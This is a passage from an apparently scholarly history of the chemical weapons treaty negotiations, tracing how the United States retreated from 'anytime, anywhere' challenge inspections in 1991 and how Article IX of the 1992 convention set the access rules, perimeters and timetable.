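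Challenge inspections fitted this system badly because they would arise from suspicion, and the Fourth Amendment gives people more protection when the government suspects them of wrongdoing. The obvious solution was to ask a judge for a warrant, but if the judge refused, the United States would breach the treaty by keeping out inspectors it was obliged to admit.

Stockton suggested that challenge inspections of declared plants could come under the rules for closely regulated industries. Another option was to change the treaty so that a government could refuse an inspection that conflicted with its "legal obligations". The United States already wanted such a right at undeclared sites when he did his study. Congress could then tell judges to issue warrants for those sites under a lower standard than police must meet in a criminal search. If a judge still refused a warrant, the United States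 would not have broken the treaty.

This would have solved the American problem but left everyone else somewhat worse off. A government planning to cheat could pass a law forbidding foreigners to enter certain factories. Unless the treaty had some way to tell real constitutional limits from laws passed to block inspections, an exception for "legal obligations" would bring back much of the right of refusal that the United States had spent years trying to remove.

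The inspections could cause trouble before anyone entered a building. To stop a violator from moving evidence, inspectors would want to secure the site's perimeter, which might mean detaining people, searching vehicles and pointing monitoring equipment at private property. Stockton recommended that detentions be as brief as possible and that private passenger cars be exempt from searches. He also wanted to limit monitoring equipment to devices that picked up little information unrelated to the treaty.

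The Fifth Amendment raised two further issues. It protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves, and an inspection might uncover a crime, so Stockton proposed barring prosecutors from using forced testimony or evidence from inspections. The amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A company that lost a trade secret because of an inspection might claim that the government had taken its property, so Stockton wanted a procedure for paying such claims.

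He was fairly optimistic overall. He concluded that careful legislation would allow most inspections to go ahead "with strong legal support", and that some changes to the treaty would strengthen the legal position further. In 1998, Congress passed a law to carry out the treaty.

The constitutional objection was therefore real, but it applied only to private property. It also long predated the American change of mind, since it lay behind the right of refusal in Article XI of the 1984 draft. The amendment could justify keeping some version of that right, but not weaker rules for an air base or a government laboratory.

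### Would inspectors catch a careful violator?

A government might accept the loss of some secrets if inspections were certain to expose a cheat. Nobody could promise that.

When the Senate was considering the missile treaty, the deputy director of central intelligence asked in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* whether the treaty guaranteed that the Soviets could not hide a missile somewhere on their territory, and answered "No". A chemical stockpile would be even easier to hide, because a missile is large and has a launcher and support vehicles.

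This doubt made inspections less attractive, because the United States might expose its own secrets for only a modest chance of finding a violation. A violator would know when the inspectors were coming and could clean up before they arrived. If they then left without proof, the violator could claim to have been cleared.

But the deputy director contrasted the missile treaty's limited inspections with "anytime, anywhere inspections without a possibility of refusal", and thought only the latter could offer more. His testimony could therefore support stricter rules for chemical weapons just as well as weaker ones. Deterrence is another reason for stricter rules, since a violator who faces a one-in-four chance of exposure may still decide to destroy his stockpile, particularly if other governments would respond by rearming or breaking off relations.

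Inspectors would also have no authority in countries that stayed outside the treaty. Friedersdorf said that about 15 states besides the two superpowers were believed to have chemical weapons or to be trying to get them. He warned that their absence would affect the American decision on ratification. In September 1987 the State Department was studying whether to keep a "security stockpile". The United States was thus looking for protection against dangers that even perfect inspections could not remove, and this may have made some officials less willing to sacrifice much for inspections.

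### Between full access and refusal

Governments had an option between giving inspectors access everywhere and turning them away. In February 1984 Britain had already proposed that a government refusing an inspection should offer another way to establish the facts.

European arms control agreements put similar ideas into practice in 1990. The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments on military openness, made inspections mandatory but let the inspected country keep inspectors away from "sensitive points". The treaty on conventional forces in Europe went further and let a country refuse a challenge inspection, but a country that refused had to give all reasonable assurance that the area contained no weapons covered by the treaty.

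Inspectors under the European treaty could also meet restrictions after they arrived. Their escorts could deny them access to sensitive points, which were supposed to be as few as possible, and to objects under covers. The escorts had to state whether any of these held equipment limited by the treaty. They could also keep closed any container that measured less than two metres in any direction. This rule protected many secrets and did little to weaken verification, because a tank would not fit in a container that small.

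A filing cabinet could hold several chemical shells, so the size rule would have been useless in a chemical weapons treaty. If inspectors had relied on a statement from the escorts, they would have had only the inspected government's word. Under the missile treaty, inspectors could check a covered object by asking the host to uncover part of it, measure it or weigh it. Even after these checks, a chemical inspector might need a sample, and sampling was one of the things that worried the host most.

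Still, the European treaty gave the United States a recent precedent for limiting access while still requiring the host to show that it was complying. It also showed that a treaty could include a right of refusal and have a serious inspection system. The precedent was weaker than it looked, because tanks and aircraft are much easier than chemical weapons to find by other means. A country that refused an inspection of its armoured units would still have had to hide them from satellites.

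### Which concern mattered most?

The United States changed its mind slowly, and does not appear to have dropped its position as soon as Shevardnadze accepted it. Late in 1988 the State Department's *Fact Sheet* for talks with the British government still described the 1984 American draft as the basis for negotiations, though it said that solutions to the remaining issues were "not immediately apparent". By the end of 1989 the two superpowers had agreed on a verification experiment and an exchange of data, in a memorandum that Bernauer reprinted.

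The doubts grew under George Bush, who took office in January 1989. He had presented the open invitation in Geneva himself, so this was not a new president discarding his predecessor's idea.

Greco gave the most direct explanation. In November 1991, he wrote that the American administration was increasingly inclined to question unconditional inspections and to favour "a limited right of refusal". He thought the main reason was the danger that sensitive national security information would leak, which he distinguished from the chemical industry's commercial worries. He also noted that this security concern had become prominent only recently, after some time in the background. That timing would make sense if the danger had seemed remote until the treaty was close.

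Greco was an outside observer in Rome, and the paper cannot establish what American officials said to each other in private. But evidence from Washington supports the same explanation. Reagan ordered work on protecting secret sites in 1984, and officials spoke openly about espionage when they cut back the missile inspections in 1987. They were therefore worried about government secrets years before Stockton and his colleagues began their constitutional study in February 1991.

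The thaw with Moscow may also have played a part. A friendlier Soviet Union gave the United States less reason to search Soviet bases, while American secrets were as valuable as before. This is harder to establish, because the thaw generally made arms control more intrusive. Greco credited it with treaties that were more intrusive than any before them, some of which the United States had worked hard to get.

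Industry's concerns and constitutional objections probably affected the details of the retreat more than the decision to retreat. Companies wanted their information kept confidential, and lawyers needed a way to reconcile surprise inspections with the rules on warrants. Both could get much of what they wanted without changing the rules for military bases. The officials responsible for secret weapons and intelligence sites needed those rules changed, because the original American proposal was aimed at the kind of places they ran.

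## What did the United States ask for in 1991, and how did others respond?

On 13 May 1991, President George Bush announced that the United States would destroy its entire chemical weapons stockpile within ten years of a worldwide ban and, once the treaty was in force, would not use such weapons even in response to a chemical attack. Two months later, American negotiators asked the Conference on Disarmament for much weaker challenge inspections than those Bush had presented there in 1984.

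### The May announcement

Until then the United States had planned to keep a small reserve, like the "security stockpile" that the State Department was studying in 1987. In 1989 Bush proposed that the United States destroy 98 per cent of its stocks during the treaty's first eight years. It would destroy the other 2 per cent only after every country able to make chemical weapons had joined, so one country could have delayed this indefinitely by refusing to join. According to *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, the administration wanted to be able to retaliate in kind and to give other countries a reason to negotiate seriously.

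In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit this remainder to 500 tons of chemical agent. The United States would have kept a little under 2 per cent of the 29,000 tons it had declared. Even so, 500 tons is five times the amount of nerve agent that would matter in many conflicts.

Only the two superpowers supported the idea. Other Western governments thought it would discourage early agreement on a treaty. Developing countries objected that they would have to give up significant weapons while the United States and others kept theirs.

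Bush dropped the reserve in May, and the Soviet Union readily agreed. He also proposed that members of the treaty refuse to trade in weapons-related materials with countries that did not join, and he told his ambassador in Geneva to ask for a target date. On 20 June the Conference instructed its chemical weapons committee to strive for a final agreement by 1992, as the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) records. The committee held an extra session from 8 to 19 July.

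On 8 August, Elaraby, the Egyptian ambassador, thanked the United States for taking "two stumbling-blocks out of our way" (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Six Hundred and First Plenary Meeting*, 1991). He dated the US initiative to the previous year, but his description fits the May announcement. He still wanted governments that had reserved a right to retaliate under the Geneva Protocol to renounce that right when they signed the new treaty. Bush's promise would take effect only when the treaty entered into force, which could be years later.

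Giving up the reserve made strict inspections more valuable to the United States. Without 500 tons of nerve agent for answering a surprise chemical attack in kind, the country would depend more on finding a hidden stockpile before anyone used it. But the administration had been trying to weaken the inspections since the previous August.

### From closed areas to negotiated access

The first attempt followed a policy review in August 1990. The administration decided, for national security reasons, that the treaty should limit challenge inspections near certain installations. American diplomats informally raised the idea with some members of the Conference, who objected that it would create loopholes. GAO reports that the American delegation never formally presented this version to the full Conference.

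In March 1991 the administration outlined a second version, which replaced special treatment for certain places with a negotiation at each site. Inspectors would have guaranteed access inside the final perimeter, the agreed boundary of the area under inspection. They would negotiate with the inspected state over how much they could see there, and if they disagreed, the inspected state would decide.

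The inspected state would also have much more time, up to 168 hours (seven days), to let the team in. A similar British proposal allowed 48 hours, the same notice that Bernauer found in the American draft of 1984. Some governments told the Americans that seven days would let a violator remove or conceal the evidence.

On 15 July, midway through the committee's extra session, the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan submitted a "recommended text" (CD/CW/WP.352) for the treaty's article on challenge inspections. GAO says it incorporated the American approach of March, so the deadline was probably still seven days. CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021), a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, confirms that the four governments wanted a substantially longer delay than earlier proposals allowed. They also wanted the inspected state and the inspectors to negotiate the perimeter,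 with the inspected state having final approval.

Tucker's imaginary 700-acre chemical complex shows how these rules would have worked. Suppose the requesting state wants inspectors to search the whole complex, because its informant did not say which plant was making nerve agent. The inspected state proposes a perimeter around three of the plants. The inspectors can argue for a larger one, but the inspected state does not have to approve it. Once inside, the inspectors ask to take samples from a reactor and look through the production records. The inspected state can refuse both requests and still say it has given the guaranteed access.

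The inspected state could therefore withhold almost anything, at least at the site itself. The 1984 draft had given governments no such choice at their own military bases and factories. The new proposal did not let governments refuse an inspection outright, but an uncooperative government could have limited the visit to a few unimportant buildings. Doing so would have hurt it politically, since other governments would have noticed what the inspectors did not see.

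As under Britain's 1984 plan, the delay would have helped a government hiding filled shells more than one hiding a factory.

These rules covered undeclared sites, which were the harder case and the one for which Bush had originally demanded strict rules. The United States submitted a separate paper on challenge inspections of declared facilities on 6 August.

### Britain supports the text and keeps its distance

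The British government formally backed the proposal but described it cautiously. On 25 July, an MP named Cohen asked whether the government still supported "challenge inspections, anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". Douglas Hogg, the Foreign Office minister, answered that "a system of intrusive challenge inspections" would be "an essential element" of effective verification (Hansard, 1991). He did not say how soon inspectors should arrive, which sites they could enter or whether a government could turn them away.

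Hogg had not used the slogan before the July proposal either. When another member asked a more general question on 23 May, Hogg said only that intrusive challenge inspection would be "necessary" (Hansard, 1991). His language had barely changed by July, but his July answer is more revealing because Cohen had named each condition and Hogg endorsed none of them.

In another answer that day, Hogg called the document "the US proposals", although Britain, Japan and Australia had co-sponsored it. CBW Events notes that Britain had long advocated a more probing form of managed access, in which inspectors see enough to judge compliance while the host protects its secrets. Britain also wanted a much shorter delay. It may have co-sponsored the text to keep the United States in the negotiation, hoping to tighten the rules later. Hogg did not give this reason, but it would explain why he supported the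 proposal while attributing it to the Americans.

Britain had some evidence for its own approach. In February, Britain and Germany had reported to the Conference on two joint practice challenge inspections, and in June Britain reported on practice inspections at civil chemical plants. Canada and the Netherlands had also run a practice inspection together.

The United States had reported on trial inspections too. But William Colby, a former director of the CIA, and Elisa Harris wrote in the Washington Post on 28 July that the country had not yet practised managed access for a chemical inspection at any "black" site, where the work is secret. CBW Events thought commentators had this on good authority. If they were right, the administration was asking for protection against inspections at its most secret sites before it had tested whether managed access could protect them.

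### France, the Soviet Union and Poland

France led the effort to strengthen the proposal and informally circulated amendments. In August, the press reported that these had wide support, including from the Soviet Union and the other members of the Western group. Hogg had told Parliament on 25 July that Britain had received "no formal representations" from other Western governments. Both accounts can be true, because allies could have objected in private or waited for France to draft something better.

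France had opposed factory inspections in the talks on conventional forces in Europe, where American plants would have been exempt. But under the chemical ban, every party would face the same inspections, and France had been testing them at home. On the day the four governments submitted their text, France gave the committee a report on a trial inspection at one of its industrial sites.

The Soviet Union made its case by describing a practice inspection. On 17 and 18 April, Polish inspectors had visited two Soviet military depots in Poland, one for artillery and one for equipment that protects troops against chemical and other weapons. They gave 16 hours' notice before arriving at the point of entry and reached the first depot within two hours of arriving there. They gave 15 hours' notice for the second depot.

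Iossifov, the Soviet delegate, presented the results on 8 August, with Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador, in the chair. Iossifov pointed to the short notice and said the Soviet side had not refused any request for access. He called both points directly relevant to the discussions then under way. The Soviet depots had opened in less than a day, while the United States wanted a week, but he did not criticise the American proposal by name.

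The exercise was easier than a real challenge inspection would be. The two governments had agreed on the exercise and its procedures in advance, and an artillery depot in Poland was less sensitive than a factory making secret aircraft. The Soviet Union also wanted to prove its claim that it kept no chemical weapons abroad, and the inspectors found none. Still, the exercise showed that an army could admit inspectors to a working military site at very short notice, which made a seven-day delay at every site harder to justify.

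Poland, the other partner in this exercise, welcomed the four-nation text, which its delegate, Przygodzki, called "a good basis for further work". He wanted a treaty by 1992 and thought agreement on challenge inspections would help to settle everything else. He supported using the text in the talks but may well have wanted to change much of it. In the same speech, he praised the Soviet authorities for giving inspectors full access to every place and document they had selected.

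### Governments that were already reluctant

The American retreat also risked helping governments that had never wanted strict inspections. Greco wrote in November 1991 that some developing countries were citing national security to explain their reluctance to accept procedures they considered highly intrusive. He did not name them, and they may not have been the states Bernauer had described as reluctant a year earlier.

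While the United States was demanding inspections with no right of refusal, it could tell countries that objected on security grounds that it had more military secrets than anyone and was willing to take the risk. After July 1991 it could no longer say this. A country that wanted to restrict inspectors could now cite security as the United States had, and Washington would have difficulty explaining why American secrets deserved protection and other countries' did not.

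Some governments in the Middle East had a different objection. According to GAO, American officials did not expect certain countries to ratify the treaty while a neighbour had nuclear weapons. These countries saw their chemical weapons as a deterrent to Israel, so changing the rules on perimeters would not have addressed their concern.

### The argument from Iraq

In the United States, the harshest critics compared the proposal with the inspections in Iraq. After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council had ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and sent inspectors to check. In an editorial on 25 July, the New York Times noted that Bush had abandoned similar inspections for the treaty while the United Nations was pressing Iraq to open all its chemical weapons facilities. The newspaper said the American proposal "makes a sham of Mr Bush's professed determination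 to curb proliferation".

The early results from Iraq supported the case for intrusive inspections. *Iraqi CBW Armament and the UN Special Commission*, a September 1991 article by the editors of the Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin, reports that Iraq declared its chemical weapons on 18 April. The Special Commission, the United Nations body in charge of the inspections, told Iraq that the declaration left out some weapons and sites. On 16 May Iraq handed over what it called a comprehensive list.

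Iraq later claimed that these disclosures, rather than inspectors' detective work, had shown that its arsenal was larger than it first admitted. This was partly true, because the first chemical inspection did not take place until June, a month after the second list. The team visited Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons site, and found no significant conflict with what Iraq had declared there. But Iraq knew by May that inspectors were coming and that the commission did not believe its first list. The prospect of inspections may have persuaded it to admit more, which is the kind of deterrence Bush had described in 1984.

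The inspectors learned more directly at Salman Pak, a biological research site. Iraq had said that the laboratory there tested food and drink and identified contamination. When a team led by David Kelly of Britain arrived in August, Iraqi officials said that Iraq had done work related to biological weapons there from 1986 until autumn 1990. The team found a hardened cold store suitable for keeping microbes in bulk. Iraqi officials also showed the team the crushed remains of an aerosol test chamber at a rubbish dump outside Baghdad.

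Kelly's team concluded that Iraq had tried to remove the evidence of its programme before the inspection. This finding supported the governments that objected to a seven-day delay. Iraq had months to clean up Salman Pak, but workers would not need months to crush a test chamber and cart it to a dump. The inspection still produced an important admission, and inspectors could not have seen the cold store from outside a perimeter.

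Even these results were incomplete. The Bulletin inferred in September 1991 that the biological programme had barely started before Iraq curtailed it, but warned that little reliable information was public. Five years later the United Nations was still checking Iraq's latest biological declaration. In July 1996 an inspection team abandoned its mission after two days because Iraq insisted on choosing whom the inspectors could interview. These inspectors had broad powers and still struggled for years, so inspectors who had to negotiate access to each building would probably find out much less.

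The comparison was a weaker guide to what countries would accept in a treaty. A treaty needs the consent of the countries it covers, and those with the most secrets are the hardest to persuade. Iraq had lost a war and was under orders from the Security Council. It had no say in the rules and no right to send its own inspectors to the United States, so the American government could support the most intrusive inspections in Iraq without exposing any of its own secrets.

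The editorial was right that Bush was applying different standards to Iraq and to the United States. The experience of Iraq showed how valuable broad access could be, but not that the United States or any other country would grant the same access voluntarily.

Zanders (1995), in *The 2nd Gulf War and the CBW Threat*, argued that the thaw between Washington and Moscow had weakened the drive for a global ban, because the two governments were already dealing with each other's chemical arsenals. The danger of a chemical attack during the Gulf War restored the urgency and pushed the talks towards a conclusion, though it probably did more to hasten the treaty than to strengthen its inspections.

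### Was it a unilateral concession?

Other American critics thought the proposal would damage the whole system of verification. Representative Martin Lancaster, a congressional observer of the negotiations, estimated that it would make the treaty "no better than 10 or 15 percent" verifiable. Nobody could have measured this, so the figure was a political judgement, but the reasoning behind the criticism was sound. If challenge inspections at undeclared sites were easy to frustrate, countries could spend a great deal on routine inspections and still miss the violations that mattered most.

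Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, later described both the May announcement and the abandonment of "any time, anywhere" inspections as unilateral concessions. In his paper *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Spring, 1996), expanded from his Senate testimony, he argued that the United States had given up a deterrent that had worked in the Second World War, and that hostile countries would have little reason not to use chemical weapons against it.

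The charge fits the inspection proposal better than the May announcement. The United States received something for the May decision, because the Soviet Union also gave up its claim to a reserve. With the inspection proposal, the United States had spent years persuading the Soviet Union to accept compulsory challenge inspections, then asked for weaker rules that would also make Soviet sites harder to inspect, and no other country had to offer anything in exchange.

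But Spring's own argument shows why the administration was in this position. He complained both that the United States had stopped demanding strict inspections and that inspections could be expensive for American companies. He cited an estimate that they would cost industry between $20 million and $200 million a year, and more than $1 billion if the treaty failed to protect business secrets. He also objected that the treaty gave the United States the same obligations as Costa Rica, and suggested that the United States should have special status, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

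Special status would have solved the reciprocity problem for the United States, because it could have inspected other countries more freely than they could inspect it. But it would have been very hard to negotiate. Developing countries had already rejected the 2 per cent reserve as unequal, and they had no obvious reason to accept unequal inspections.

Defenders of the retreat could reply that a strict treaty would be worthless if the United States did not join. Joining required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A diplomat in Geneva told the New York Times that the senators who voted billions for secret programmes "want to know they will be protected". Unnamed Pentagon officials said they were particularly worried about Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar. Newsweek explained that manufacturers made them from a graphite cloth hardened with special chemicals, and that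 an inspector's vapour samples might reveal the secret.

The Constitution was a weaker argument for limiting inspections. The chemical industry's main American association told GAO that it did not oppose challenge inspections. A November 1990 study for the Department of Energy concluded that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to searches by international organisations. Stockton and his colleagues concluded the opposite in 1992, so lawyers had not settled the question. In any case, the amendment did not protect the government's own bases.

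The defenders had a good argument for changing the 1984 rules. If the choice was between some restrictions on inspectors and a treaty without the United States, the restrictions were better. But that doesn't mean the inspected state needed seven days and the final word on both the perimeter and access. Britain also had nuclear and intelligence secrets, and it thought 48 hours and a more demanding form of managed access would protect them. The administration had not shown why the same approach would fail at American sites.

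Spring acknowledged that the two concessions had put the negotiations "on the fast track", although he regretted the result. The May announcement clearly sped up the talks by removing a dispute in which almost every other government opposed the superpowers. The July proposal was useful in showing what the United States would accept, but it also started a new dispute with its allies over a principle that most countries had already accepted.

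### The chairman's text

Serguei Batsanov, the Soviet ambassador who chaired the chemical weapons committee, was responsible for finding a compromise. During 1991 he held consultations, open to all delegations, on challenge inspections. The Conference worked by consensus, so France could not pass its amendments with a majority, and the United States could not impose its own version.

The committee met again from 30 September to 11 October, according to a report by the Conference on Disarmament (1992). On the last day Batsanov issued a four-page working paper, the UN's *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (1991), known as CD/CW/WP.371. It contained the outcome of his consultations and was meant as "the basis for further elaboration of the Article". When the delegates returned to Geneva on 18 November, they had a common draft to work from but no final agreement.

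## What compromise did the 1992 treaty text reach?

Adolf Ritter von Wagner, the German ambassador, took over the chemical weapons committee in January 1992, with instructions from the Conference on Disarmament to complete the treaty that year. At first he ran the talks on challenge inspections himself. On 9 June, at his suggestion, the committee handed them to Michael Weston, the British ambassador. It chose Ahmad Kamal of Pakistan and Gérard Errera of France as "main advocates" on the subject, according to the Conference's final report on the talks.

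The choice of Kamal and Errera suggests that by June 1992 the main argument was between Western governments and developing countries that feared other states would misuse the inspections. A year earlier, the loudest argument had been between the United States and its allies.

Von Wagner presented a complete draft treaty on 22 June. He recorded what the delegates had agreed, or nearly agreed, and wrote his own solutions for the rest. He explained his choices four days later in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). He wanted governments to judge the draft as a whole, since a country that disliked one article might gain from another. This was sensible in a body that worked by consensus, because no inspection rule would have pleased everyone by itself.

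### How far apart the delegations were

Von Wagner described the rival positions without naming the governments that held them. Some delegations would have given the inspected state only a few hours to prepare, some would have accepted 72 hours, and others wanted 144, a day less than the United States had requested in 1991. There was "even a proposal in the air" to allow six months, long enough to dismantle a small weapons plant completely.

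Delegations disagreed just as widely about access. Their positions ranged from letting inspectors see nearly everything to letting a government, in exceptional cases, offer them only a flight over the site. Some delegations in between wanted full access, limited only by managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

The remaining dispute was over who should control the process. Some governments wanted the organisation's staff to carry out every request without question. Others feared frivolous or abusive requests, and one group wanted two-thirds of the Executive Council to approve an inspection before it could start. Some also wanted quotas on inspections, but Von Wagner left them out of the text. Opponents had argued that quotas would make challenge inspections look like a normal procedure, when they were meant for exceptional cases.

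### What each side gained and gave up

The United States kept managed access and won an explicit right to protect national security. It also obtained a clause on constitutional limits and more time than the 48 hours Britain had proposed. In return, it accepted a delay of less than seven days and lost the power to shrink the inspected area. In August, the American delegation said it was prepared to sign, but listed subjects on which the text lacked some of its preferred positions, naming challenge inspection first. It did not specify those positions, but given what it had requested the year before, it probably wanted more protection for its own sites.

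France and the other supporters of strict inspections gave up their demand for nearly unrestricted access. In return, they got inspections by international teams at both declared and undeclared sites. The French delegation said this system had "a real deterrent value", and 17 other delegations, including the American and British ones, endorsed its statement. Both sides of the 1991 dispute within the Western group could therefore support the text.

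Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gave developing countries several protections against abuse. The Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. After an inspection, it considers whether the requesting state abused its right to request one and, if so, whether that state should pay some of the cost. The requesting state may send an observer only if the inspected state agrees. The inspected state should normally agree, and the final report records any refusal.

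The Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority of all its members, which was a serious defeat for the governments that had wanted the Council to approve each inspection. If approval had required two-thirds of the 41 members, starting an inspection would have taken 28 votes. Under the treaty, it takes 31 votes to stop one, so an inspection goes ahead if at least 11 members do not vote against it. Developing countries hold a majority of the seats, but not enough to stop an inspection on their own.

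Pakistan objected to this in a statement included in the Conference on Disarmament's report to the UN General Assembly. Pakistan complained that the treaty left the Council watching inspections "from the side lines", and that smaller states in particular could not protect sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons. Egypt also thought the Council's powers were inadequate. China called the inspections "extremely intrusive and short-noticed" and warned that they threatened the legitimate rights of developing countries.

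These objections show how much the argument had changed since 1984. The Soviet Union had been the main opponent of compulsory inspection, but it dissolved in December 1991 and Russia took its place in Geneva. Russia told the committee in August 1992 that two provisions, both concerning money, made the draft unacceptable. It did not want to pay for verifying the destruction of its own weapons, and it wanted a definition of equipment that would let it convert old weapons plants to civilian use. It did not list challenge inspections among its objections.

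Developing countries made some of their gains in other parts of the package. Many of them resented the Australia Group, whose members restricted exports of chemicals and equipment that could help a weapons programme. The Group promised in August to seek to remove such restrictions between members of the treaty, according to Peru's delegation, which welcomed the promise. Pakistan was not satisfied, because the treaty itself did not require the restrictions to end.

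By the last weeks, delegates were bargaining over individual words. In the June draft, printed by the Conference on Disarmament, the inspected state "shall be under the obligation to provide access" within the requested perimeter. The final version reads "shall provide access". Mexico was probably referring to this change when it complained that von Wagner had tied the deletion of "be under the obligation" to keeping the Council's decision-making rules as they were. The deletion made little legal difference, since "shall" already creates an obligation and Article IX still uses the word "obligation", but it seems to have mattered enough to someone to become part of a bargain.

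Mexico and Cuba also complained that the negotiators had rushed the ending to meet a deadline. France answered that more negotiation had no realistic chance of producing a better text. China and Pakistan recorded their reservations but let the draft go forward. Consensus at that stage required only that no government block the text, not that every government approve it, so some governments already had grievances about the inspections before the treaty opened for signature.

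### A request and twelve hours' notice

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains the main rights and duties, and Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. Suppose the United States wants an inspection of the imaginary 700-acre complex from Tucker's exercise, and the inspectors plan to land at noon on a Monday.

The United States can first ask the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, whether a team is available. If none is, it can wait without revealing its suspicions. It then sends the request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The request must name the country to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the part of the treaty that the country may have violated. It must also include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion.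 The word "appropriate" seems to let a government keep an intelligence source secret, but one that withheld too much might have trouble persuading the Council that its request was serious.

The United States can withhold the site's location until the Director-General needs it to notify the inspected state. That notice must arrive at least 12 hours before the team is due to land, so the government running the complex would have to receive it by midnight on Sunday night. Von Wagner expected this secrecy to strengthen deterrence by leaving the inspected state little time to prepare.

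The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. Neither the United States nor the inspected state may take part in the decision. Preparations continue while the Council deliberates, so members cannot delay the inspection by doing nothing. Because the location may come later than the request, the Council might have to decide before it knows exactly where the inspectors are going. That would make it harder for a friendly Council member to warn the suspected government, but also harder for members to judge whether the request was reasonable.

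This procedure gives an accuser more power than the 1984 American draft, with its five-state panel, would have. No other government has to approve a request, and a small country with no seat on the Council can start the inspection process.

### From the airport to the site

The inspectors land at noon on Monday and tell the host government their mandate. None of them may be a citizen of the United States or of the country under inspection. The government has 24 hours, until noon on Tuesday, to accept the perimeter the United States requested or propose an alternative.

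The alternative perimeter must contain the whole requested perimeter. The inspected state can therefore move the boundary outwards but cannot exclude the plant that the accuser most wants inspectors to see. This rule is the clearest improvement on the July 1991 proposal, and it removed much of the danger in giving the inspected state a say over the boundary.

The alternative perimeter should also stay fairly close to the requested one. Under the treaty, the government should try to achieve this in at least two of three ways: keeping the area from growing much, keeping the two lines a short and uniform distance apart, and making part of the requested perimeter visible from the alternative one. Because the wording is "should" rather than "must", a stubborn government could probably set its line some distance outside the requested one.

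The government must bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours of landing, by midnight on Tuesday night, whether or not the two sides have agreed. If they still disagree, they can keep negotiating there for up to 72 hours after the team arrives. If they don't agree in that time, the government's alternative becomes the final perimeter.

Even if the government wins this argument, it must give the inspectors access no later than 108 hours after they land, which in this example is midnight on Friday night. That access must be within the perimeter that the United States originally requested. The deadline for ending the perimeter negotiations falls at the same moment only if the journey to the site took the full 36 hours. If the team reached the site 12 hours after landing, the negotiations would have to end by the 84th hour, but the government could still wait until the 108th to give access.

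The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. If the inspectors enter at the last permitted moment, they have until about noon on Tuesday of the following week. A government that used every delay could therefore keep the inspectors out for longer than the 84 hours they would have inside.

The longest wait for access is 120 hours, or five days, from the notice. Von Wagner thought 48 hours would be normal, and that only governments that could not open a site sooner because of secrets unrelated to chemical weapons would take longer. But Part X does not require a government to prove that it needs the extra time. For an undeclared site, the only firm deadline for access is at 108 hours, and a government with something to hide would have good reason to use all the time allowed.

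Declared sites have a much faster timetable. If the United States suspected cheating at a declared weapons depot, the inspection team would have to reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing. The briefing and discussion of the inspection plan could then take no more than three hours. This makes sense because inspectors already visit these sites and the government has had time to prepare for them. But the slowest rules therefore apply to undeclared sites, where a violator is most likely to hide a weapons programme.

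### Checking what leaves

The negotiators tried to make the delay less useful to a violator by requiring the exits to be monitored. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the inspected state must begin recording all land, air and water vehicles that leave the requested perimeter. It can use traffic logs, photographs, video or readings from chemical detectors supplied by the inspectors, or it can let some of the inspectors do the recording.

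When the team reaches the perimeter, it receives these records and starts its own watch. It can photograph the traffic, look for exits the government has not mentioned, and inspect departing vehicles under managed access. If the government will not open part of a lorry, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the lorry has nothing to do with the suspected violation. Inspectors may not search people or private passenger cars as they leave. Stockton and his colleagues had recommended the exemption for cars, which makes it easier to smuggle out documents, computer disks or a few laboratory samples than nerve agent in bulk.

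Timing is a bigger weakness. The government may be notified as late as midnight on Sunday night, but it does not have to start recording traffic until midnight on Monday night. The treaty requires no record of what leaves during those 24 hours, so trucks loaded with nerve agent could drive away without appearing in any log. For the next 24 hours, until the inspection team has to be at the perimeter, the only log may be the suspected government's own.

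The accuser may still be able to gather evidence during this period. The United States would know roughly when the notice was due and could try to have a satellite overhead, and a convoy leaving a chemical complex in the middle of the night would be useful evidence. A country without satellites would have to rely on an ally that had them. The rules on exits therefore help more against a government that reacts slowly than against one that has loaded its lorries in advance.

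As soon as they reach the perimeter, the inspectors can also take air, soil and waste-water samples and wipe surfaces in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside it. If a factory had recently been making mustard or nerve agent, its drains might contain traces. A team that arrived on Tuesday night and did not enter until Friday night would have three days for this work. A government that had pushed the perimeter outwards would have made the sampling harder, since residues are generally easier to find near their source.

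### Secrets, constitutions and other proof

Even after inspectors are entitled to enter, the government does not have to show them everything. It can protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment or limiting how many buildings the team may choose to inspect. The two sides negotiate which places the inspectors may see and what they may do there, including whether they may take samples.

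The treaty requires a government to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional duties it has concerning property rights or searches and seizures. This wording closely fits the Fourth Amendment. If a judge refused a warrant for a privately owned American plant, the United States could cite the clause and argue that it had still complied. The same paragraph lets governments take the steps needed to protect national security, including at their own sites.

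The constitutional clause is narrower than the exception for "legal obligations" that Stockton had suggested, because most governments find it harder to change their constitutions than to pass an ordinary law. A dictatorship might change its constitution just as easily, so the treaty also prohibits governments from using either the constitutional or the national security provision to conceal a violation.

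That last rule is correct but hard to apply. An honest government and a cheating one might both cite national security to keep inspectors out of a room, and the inspectors could not tell which was cheating without seeing inside. Neither Article IX nor Part X gives a neutral party the power to order access during the inspection.

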